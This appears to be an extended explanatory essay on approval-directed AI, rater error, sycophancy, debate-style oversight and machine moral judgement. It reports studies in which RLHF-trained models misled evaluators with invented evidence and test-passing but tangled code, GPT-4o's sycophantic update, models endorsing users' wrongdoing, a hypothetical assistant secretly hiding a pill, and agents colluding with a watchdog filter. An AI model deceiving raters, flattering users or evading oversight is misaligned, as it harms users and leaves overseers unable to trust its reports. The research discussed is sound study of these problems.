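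This is close to the generalisation that worried Yudkowsky. Christiano replies that the system would treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it whenever it predicted that people would object. His defence depends on whether the predictor can identify where the approximation fails. Developers can make this more likely by deliberately asking raters about extreme actions, though they cannot think of every one in advance.

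### Goals inside the system

A system could also pursue goals while it works out what people would approve of, because it might choose its calculations by how much they help it predict ratings. Christiano's solution was to choose these calculations by approval too, so that the system performs each one because Hugh would approve of it. Christiano thought this could work better than maximising Hugh's ratings, because even if Hugh would overrate an action he misunderstood, he would still disapprove of a search for actions that exploit his misunderstandings.

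A program can't choose every step this way. A computer has to move numbers around in its memory to work out whether Hugh would approve of anything, so it can't first check whether he would approve of moving them. At the lowest level, a program follows its instructions without evaluating them. Christiano pointed out that the same is true of goal-directed programs.

Neural networks make the solution harder to apply, because their internal steps are not laid out as choices that a person could rate. Training only adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. In 2014, Christiano doubted that a blind search of this kind could produce an approval-directed system. A program that maximised reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as people do not reliably maximise their number of children even though evolution selected them for reproduction. He later withdrew the conclusion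 and made this case a priority for his research.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gave a reason to think that a faulty internal goal would do limited damage. The system starts afresh with each action and rejects actions that would get a low rating. The internal goal would therefore have to cause irreversible trouble while the system was choosing a single action, which he found mostly implausible.

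In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe how a single action could be enough. A system might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its future behaviour to them. Myopic training doesn't reward such a step, but the strengths it does reward might come with a tendency to reason this way. Under the highest-approval rule, the step would still need the highest predicted rating, so the danger is greatest when the step's description doesn't reveal its purpose.

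### The limit set by the rater's ability

An approval-directed system takes an action only if the action looks good to both the system and the rater. Christiano concluded that the less able of the two limits the quality of the system's decisions. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that the rater thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a move in Go. In the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A rater would have marked it down, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

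They accept this loss because Go is unusual. Its rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most other tasks, a strange action with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the scoring, and people often cannot tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant actions to avoid the harmful ones. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not think this trade-off was worthwhile for existing systems, and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

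The rater's limits also restrict the system less than the chess example suggests. Hugh could rate smaller decisions, such as which continuations the chess program should examine next. Thousands of sensible decisions like these could add up to better play than Hugh's own. Recognising a good plan is also often easier than thinking of one, especially if the system explains the plan or other AI systems help the rater.

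The rater also doesn't have to know the right answer. Christiano imagines a system that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice, a person only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the system's evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system trained on a rater's judgement can do better than the rater. Suppose the rater would follow the policy π if they did the task themselves. For each action, they predict how well they would do if the system took that action and they then took over. If the predictions are accurate, and the approval equals the predicted later reward, then

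rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) = Q_π(s, a)

where Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking a once and following π from then on. The rater's own choice is one of the available actions, so the highest value can't be lower than the value of that choice. Taking the best action at every step therefore does at least as well as the rater would from any situation:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

If π is the best possible policy, MONA's policy is optimal too. In this setting, MONA's policy is limited by how well the rater can predict rather than how well they can perform the task. But few raters could accurately predict how well they would do after an action as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's 37th move.

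### The stand-in for the rater

In Demski's comparison, the present rater examines the plan to manipulate them and rejects it. In practice, a predictor has to estimate the rater's judgement. If it fails to detect that a plan is manipulative, the system can choose a plan the rater would have rejected.

Byrnes thinks the rater's ignorance also becomes a more serious limit, because the system uses a copy of the rater's judgement in place of the rater. If a system that designs new technology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, the predictor cannot predict the rater's opinion of the idea, because the rater doesn't know what the phrase means.

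Byrnes does not believe that Christiano's proposed training methods solve these problems, but offers human pride as evidence that something like approval-direction is possible. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being disgusted by it, so he drops it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward for actions that people we admire would approve of. The imagined Hugh has the same role as the predictor in an approval-directed system.

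The analogy also illustrates the approach's weaknesses. Alex's behaviour depends on what he believes Hugh values, and he may be wrong. Byrnes also concedes that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride, in which case Alex would deceive Hugh.

In the replies, one commenter suggested that people have the same limit as approval-directed systems. The most gifted people may choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy partly because others can check results in mathematics. If so, the human example does not prove that the limit can be overcome. The commenter also wondered whether people who do good are safe partly because their intelligence is limited, a safeguard that someone could remove from an AI. Another commenter suspected that Alex's honesty is a long-term strategy, since Hugh would turn against him on discovering the trick.

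Byrnes answered that the claim was narrower. Some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. A brain can therefore work this way, and studying how might help engineers, though Byrnes has no plan yet for building such a system.

A commenter also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Alex may never learn that he has misjudged Hugh. Developers who use the highest-approval rule can at least keep comparing the predictor's scores with new ratings from real people, although this won't correct the raters' own mistakes.

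## When the rater cannot judge the action

Raters' mistakes do the most damage when many raters make the same one, because the predictor learns it along with everything else.

Raters sometimes lack knowledge, like those who marked down doing nothing about the skipped dose because they had not read the leaflet. Sometimes they like being agreed with, so a man who rates his own assistant and believes his pills do him no good may prefer an assistant that tells him he is right. The description of an action can also persuade raters instead of informing them. "Help him take his medicine with dinner, without any fuss" sounds kind, but it may describe hiding the pill in his food.

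These failures need different remedies. The leaflet would help raters who don't know the rule about late doses, but it wouldn't make the man enjoy being contradicted or clarify what "without any fuss" means.

### Why selection finds the raters' mistakes

Let m be the raters' own error, r − V, where r is the average rating and V is considered approval. If the predictor is perfect, meaning that it always outputs r, the highest-approval rule picks the action with the largest V + m. Take again the case in which the man should leave out the skipped dose because the next one is due in two hours. The numbers are invented.

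| Candidate action, as described to raters | V | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him to skip this dose, because the next is due soon | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Remind him to take his pill | 0.40 | +0.42 | 0.82 |
| Help him take his medicine with dinner, without any fuss | 0.04 | +0.84 | 0.88 |

The assistant hides the pill, although no part of the system was trying to deceive anyone. The generator wrote many descriptions, partly at random, and one happened to leave out the fact that mattered. Honest descriptions are at a disadvantage because they have to mention an action's drawbacks.

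When raters cannot judge an action, its wording can mislead them into approving it. More ratings reduce the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but they do not reduce this problem, because the predictor only learns from them more exactly which wordings mislead people.

### Wrong answers that win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

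The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two predictors of human approval, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a predictor, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

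35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged work the models produced before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
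|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing at random between two answers.

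The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. But the model had learned to write tangled programs that the students could not follow or fully check in the time they had, so they had to judge them by testing. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. In the reading task, the trained model persuaded evaluators by inventing more convincing evidence, including statistics, and by no longer contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

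When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that training on approval caused the misleading errors. A detector could almost perfectly identify a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the approval-trained models, which nobody had intended to make misleading.

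These models were small, with about seven billion weights, and longer time limits might have changed the result. Reinforcement learning also changes the generator, so it can teach a model new ways to mislead. Under the highest-approval rule, the only misleading descriptions available are those the generator already produces, although a larger N provides more of them.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

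ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and these ratings probably contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal based on the ratings, among other changes. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

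OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what went wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. It thinks the new changes together weakened the influence of its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favoured more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test of the clicks alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

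The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the model did well on standard tests. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

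### How people rate an answer that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorse what users do and how people rate the endorsement. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by people the community had judged to be at fault. The models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of these posts. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

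In three experiments, 2,405 people either imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some received replies that took their side, and others received replies that did not. The first group rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also became 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence.

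The difference was between about half a point and one point on the seven-point quality scale. That is small, but under the highest-approval rule even a mild preference among raters can decide which reply the system gives. If two replies are otherwise equally good and the agreeable one has a predicted rating of 5.5 against 5.0 for the other, the system gives the agreeable one every time.

The Reddit posts also suggest a partial remedy, which is for developers to collect ratings from people other than the person the system is talking to. Strangers had condemned the conduct of the posts' authors, while participants who put themselves in the authors' place preferred a reply that excused it. For the home-care assistant, the rater might be a carer instead of the man himself, though carers also have opinions they would like confirmed.

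Other evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. With an ordinary prompt, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, the share rose to 77 per cent, but people found the chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03).

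Cheng and colleagues compared replies that endorsed a person's conduct with replies that disapproved of it, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sympathetic chatbot with an even more sympathetic one. Both results would follow if people's ratings rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. A system that maximised those ratings would agree with users up to that point, which could still be well past what is good for them.

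Agreeable advice also did less harm in the second study. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for the chatbot's bias and still pick up useful information. The more sycophantic version did not bring people's decisions closer together.

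### Sycophancy in current models

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The bias has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Developers have had more success reducing open flattery. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that rated the intensity of praise in long conversations. The average was 1.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5 when the researchers used the models through the API.

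Klem and Peters looked at subtler forms. They gave four models 1,000 Reddit disputes twice, once as told by each side, and asked for a one-word verdict. A model that clears both sides of the same dispute is agreeing with whoever is speaking. The test doesn't require judging who was at fault, although the researchers chose disputes in which the community had blamed one side. They ran it through both the API and the consumer app. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of disputes through the API and 43.0 per cent through the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the app.

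They also scored longer replies for softened criticism, for reassurance, and for accepting the user's version of events. Pooling all the measures gives these rates:

| Model | Programmers' interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of this is ordinary tact, which people may reasonably want. The study cannot show what causes the differences, though companies add instructions to their apps that researchers don't see. Most tests of sycophancy use the API, so for three of these four models they would understate how much sycophancy the public gets.

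Models can also respond to the same pressure in opposite ways. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* tested how readily six commercial models encourage hasty decisions.

That 2026 paper describes a user in distress who wanted to hear that a decision was right. Claude Opus declined to say so and asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere new or only to escape. Unlike the other five models, it treated the user's distress as a reason for more caution.

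### A second system that objects

Christiano's main answer to fallible raters is to help them. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a second learner, B, helps the rater by looking for faults in what the first learner, A, proposes.

1. A proposes an action. In 99 per cent of cases, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1 per cent, B sees the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B lets it pass, B scores 0 and the system carries out the action.
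3. If B challenges, the system calls in a human operator.
4. The operator investigates with as many AI assistants as necessary. These work by the same procedure, except that B gets a chance to challenge every one of their actions.
5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Out of 10,000 actions, B would see about 100. If it challenged a tenth of those, the operator would have ten cases to study and could spend hours on each.

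B does best by challenging only when the operator is more likely than not to uphold the challenge. If the operator will uphold it with probability p, challenging earns B an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and silence earns 0. A learns only from the cases the operator scores, so it does best by treating every action as one the operator will examine.

Suppose A proposes to help the man take his medicine with dinner, without any fuss. B challenges, the operator asks an assistant what the action involves, and the assistant finds that the pill goes into the food. A gets −1 and B gets +1. But the procedure trains A more than it protects the man, because if A proposes something dangerous, there is a 99 per cent chance that the system will do it without review.

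The proposal depends on three requirements. Explicability means that A can explain its actions nearly as well as it chooses them, which also limits how small an action can be. Efficacy means that an operator with AI assistants can judge a proposed action as well as an operator as clever as the assistants could. Soundness means that A cannot learn to find bad actions that survive all criticism, or actions whose description damages the operator's judgement.

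Efficacy is the remedy for raters who lack knowledge, but it is hard to achieve because the operator has no answer key for training the assistants. Soundness concerns persuasion. Operators can improve it by running the procedure, seeing which tricks work and correcting for them, but this doesn't help when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Christiano also distinguishes lies, which B can rebut, from threats or attacks on the operator's computer, which could produce an approval before B has said anything.

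None of the requirements directly addresses an operator's preference for agreement. The operator scores both A and B, so an operator who hates to be contradicted will teach B not to contradict them.

Christiano had once included another safeguard, a filter he called a watchdog. This slightly less intelligent program would screen anything from A or B before the operator read it. He dropped the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, and then its lower intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

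### Whether help makes raters more accurate

Nobody appears to have tested this full procedure with people, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. They ran the checker up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

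The checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker only 60.5 per cent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

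Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Showing them the checker's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best and brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. When raters also saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. But as raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

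Reading the same verdict might make raters agree more closely. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the later ratings, but with only four raters, the narrower range could also be chance. Raters can also agree more closely without becoming more accurate, and this study had no correct answer to compare the ratings with.

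In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from the help they tested. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that they knew to be right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

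The arithmetic shows why help of this kind struggles. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so a person who always deferred to it would be right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose that help raises such a person's accuracy by x on the questions the model gets wrong and lowers it by y on the others. The net gain is

0.25x − 0.75y

which is positive only if x is more than three times y. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, x has to be more than 19 times y. As models improve, help that makes people more suspicious has to become much more precise to be worth having.

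In the second study, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either people or models working alone. Their analysis suggests that participants did well partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy doesn't help a rater judge an action beyond their own knowledge.

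In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so they became less accurate as the consultants improved. An opponent might prevent this by pointing out what the consultant left out. According to Jain and colleagues, however, earlier studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

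*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) brings debate closest to the approval predictor because it uses the judge's verdicts as training labels. It compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, and reports that debate did better. The paper mainly studies label quality rather than ways to assist people, so it is only indirect evidence about human raters. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

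## How far an approval score is from a moral judgement

Raters can have all the relevant facts, an honest description and plenty of time, and still approve of something wrong. Giving them this help only brings their ratings closer to what they would approve of after careful thought, which is still an opinion about what is right.

### The hidden pill, from score to right action

In another version of the example of the pill in the man's food, the raters are his own family. He understands what the pills are for and has refused them for a week, and his family are frightened. The scores in this example are invented.

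| Quantity | Score for hiding the pill |
|---|---|
| Predicted rating, f | 0.74 |
| Average rating the family give, r | 0.70 |
| The family's considered approval, V | 0.60 |
| What is morally right, M | 0.05 |

Measuring against what is right adds a third term, V − M, to the predictor's total error:

f − M = (f − r) + (r − V) + (V − M)

or 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.69. (The number for M is a convenience, since not everyone thinks that rightness comes in degrees.)

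The predictor has misjudged the family's ratings only slightly, but the family rated in haste. Given a week to think, some of them realise that he may stop eating if he finds out, so their approval falls to 0.60. More thought does not make them agree with him, even though they have the facts right, because they would still rather deceive him than lose him. He would rather decide for himself, and after the same amount of thought he would rate the action 0.02.

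The table assumes he is right. M might be much higher if he could no longer understand what the pills were for. Making him the rater would fix this case but not every case, because he might approve of an assistant that told his daughter he had taken his pills when he had thrown them away.

### Delphi

Wynn and colleagues used people's average ratings to decide which of their 50 actions were bad. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, applies the same idea to almost any everyday action a user can describe in a sentence. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it most fully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

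The Commonsense Norm Bank combines four existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. About 1.5 million concern everyday social norms. The rest cover short stories with a moral and an immoral action, offensive social media posts, and clear-cut moral cases. Researchers produced many of the examples by rewording others, such as by turning statements into questions or reversing them, so the total overstates how many separate decisions people made. Where the source datasets include demographic information, most crowdworkers were white, educated Americans.

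Delphi is a language model with 11 billion weights. For each action, it outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "It's rude".

Crowdworkers checked Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples it had not been trained on, three people to each answer, and accepted 92.8 per cent. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent when its prompt included sample judgements. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without samples. Since samples helped GPT-3 so much, part of Delphi's lead probably comes from having learned the style of these judgements.

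The gains from more data shrank quickly. Delphi was 86.9 per cent accurate when trained on 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly 1,700, and 93.2 per cent accurate when trained on all of them. A thousand times as much data therefore removed about half of the errors.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add details to simple actions. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When an added detail shifted people's judgements, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the shift.

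One test of Delphi used a form of the highest-approval rule. A small language model generated several continuations of a story, and the system kept those Delphi scored highest on morality. People then rated the finished stories on qualities such as care and fairness. The stories scored 12.1 to 30.5 per cent higher than those from the strongest rival methods, and the writing was no worse.

### Rewording, bias and strange verdicts

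To test Delphi for bias, Jiang and colleagues paired 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3 per cent of them, but the error rate was 6.07 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

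They suggest that Delphi has learned people's hopes for equality as well as their prejudices. Another reading is that the original sentence is partly a claim about the world, where poor people's rights often go unprotected, and only the version with "should" is clearly a moral claim. On either reading, the judgements in the data mix how things are with how they ought to be.

Members of the public got stranger verdicts from Delphi. It answered "It's okay" to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The same article says Delphi's website added a disclaimer within days of its launch. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi also applied American manners abroad, classing eating with the left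 hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first collected people's judgements of 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the model on those judgements. This cut the error rate on the human rights sentences from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, and from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent when the sentences were worded with "should".

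The other remedy combines Delphi with written rules, for queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It works in four steps.

1. The program splits the description into parts, rewords it in several ways, and gets Delphi's verdict on each version.
2. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain.
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
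4. It looks for the largest set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions, and takes the majority verdict in that set. Delphi's verdict on the whole action counts three times as much as a rule.

Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary examples.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that a system like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate it became, mainly because a record of people's opinions becomes a norm once a machine uses it to issue verdicts. Delphi's designers had said in their original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), that they wanted to describe common moral opinion, not to prescribe anything. The 2025 paper adds that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

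Someone who uses the highest-approval rule cannot make that defence. If an assistant hides a pill because that action has the highest predicted rating, the rating has worked as a prescription for how to act, whatever its designers intended.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close to the true weight because the guessers' errors tend to cancel out. There is no comparable true value against which to check an average of moral opinions. In parts of Europe, a majority hold prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on the average opinion there could learn that discriminating against them is acceptable.

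Another complaint is that the data cover much besides morality. For example, Delphi responds "It's bad" to drinking soy milk when you have a soy allergy, which is medical advice. This is a bigger problem for a program presented as a judge of morality than for a home-care assistant, which ought to avoid unhealthy actions as well as immoral ones.

Their last objection concerns responsibility. Ethics develops through argument, and a score contains no reasons to argue with. The crowdworkers do not know what the model will do with their answers, and the combined opinion may not be one that any particular person holds. Under the highest-approval rule, developers can at least collect new ratings when people change their minds. But a man who finds that the AI has put a pill in his dinner cannot question the people whose ratings led it to do so.

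Talat and colleagues would rather make machines safe without giving them moral judgement, the way a seat belt protects a passenger. The assistant, for example, might be designed without access to the man's food.

### A moral score as a brake

A system can use a moral score to rule actions out instead of trying to maximise it. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 25 text adventure games. They labelled players' possible actions by how harmful or helpful they were. The playing program estimated how much each action would help it win, and a separate model, trained on people's moral judgements, estimated whether the action was immoral. If that second estimate passed a threshold, the program subtracted a large penalty from the action's value. With the penalty, the program behaved less immorally and made about as much progress in the games as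 without it. Other researchers later used Delphi in a similar way.

### Moral verdicts from recent chatbots

Chatbots have learned from far more text than Delphi did, but their moral verdicts still depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. They had an AI model rewrite each dispute without changing the underlying conflict, then asked four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. In a smaller sample, they kept the story the same and changed how they asked the question.

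| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A short remark that might sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

When the researchers asked for a verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they sent only the story, the models tended to offer support and practical advice, and the figure fell to 9.2 per cent. A developer who used one of these models to score candidate actions would therefore be choosing a moral standard along with the prompt, perhaps without realising it.

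Some of the instability is reasonable, because people might waver over the same cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54.0 per cent of the rewritten stories, while verdicts that blamed the other person changed in 8.9 per cent.

Other changes are harder to defend. In one story, the narrator questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault, but when the story ended with his remark that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. This is the opposite of sycophancy, and across all the stories such remarks slightly increased the blame on the narrator.

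Models that reason at length before answering were no more consistent. They changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers asked in different ways.

Training can make verdicts more consistent without making them more independent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) describes a language model that learned to argue moral questions by reinforcement learning, with its own scores as the reward. Reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of difficult cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. But when the researchers presented disputes from each side in turn, the trained model still agreed with whoever was speaking 44.0 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

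Even a model whose verdicts were consistent and matched people's might not be a good moral judge. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests check only whether a model's verdicts match people's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues add in *Discerning What Matters* that the tests rely too much on prepackaged scenarios, in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. A home-care assistant would have to notice for itself, among everything else in the kitchen, that the man had said no.

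In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model is only imitating moral reasoning from its training data, and they recommend tests designed to detect such imitation. The distinction matters for the highest-approval rule because a predictor that gives hiding a pill a low score for the wrong reason, such as the word "hide" in the description, will give the same action a high score when it is described differently.

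### When people prefer a machine's moral advice

In some studies, people have rated moral explanations from AI above those from other people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's as better on nearly every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillon and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by a philosopher. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

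These approval ratings do not show that the advice was right, because the researchers had no separate measure of whether it was. A model can write explanations that people find convincing, and an approval predictor would probably score them highly, so the ratings could result from either good reasoning or fluent writing.

People's ratings of moral advice also depend on whether they agree with it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdict reflected how well it fitted their own beliefs and their general attitude to AI. A frightened family reading two well-written arguments about the hidden pill might give the higher rating to the one in favour of going ahead.

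### Whether approval can support an "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object to taking a machine's values from what people do or think, which they call the mimetic approach. They appeal to the principle in moral philosophy that descriptions of the world alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. An argument for hiding the pill therefore also needs a moral premise.

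1. The family approve of hiding the pill.
2. The assistant ought to do what the family approve of.
3. Therefore the assistant ought to hide the pill.

The argument is now valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise, which no number of ratings can establish. Kim and colleagues consider a more general premise, that machines ought to have our values, and find it self-defeating, because people see good and bad behaviour around them and do not want even other people to share all the values behind it. Voting does not solve the problem, since a majority can choose wrongly, as when delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. The objection therefore applies to Borda count and any other way of combining ratings.

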